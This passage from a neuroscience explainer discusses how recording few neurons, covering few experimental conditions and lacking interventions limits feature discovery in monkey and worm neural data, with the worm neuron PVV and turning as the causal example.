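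### Few neurons, few conditions and few interventions

Recording only some of the neurons makes features harder to separate. The typical overlap between two unrelated directions is 0.04 across the 586 neurons recorded in the cycling experiment, but 0.14 across the 50 or so recorded in a worm. Features that barely overlap across the whole brain area can therefore interfere with each other in the recorded sample.

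A dictionary also cannot contain features that the experiment never evoked. The two-handed cycling analysis covered 16 conditions, all variations on pedaling. Even with 2,250 natural images, a feature present in one image in a thousand would appear only about twice. Experimenters can repeat stimuli to reduce noise, but this leaves less time for new ones. Averaging over trials, as Zimnik and colleagues did with the monkey data, also removes features that occur at different times on different trials.

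The closest thing to causal evidence from a brain comes from the worms. SCA gave the neuron PVV a large weight in the factors for turning, and earlier work had shown that PVV drives turning. A causal test in monkey cortex would be harder, because silencing one neuron there would disturb many factors at once. Researchers would have to change the activity of many neurons together along one factor's direction and check whether only the matching part of the behaviour changed.
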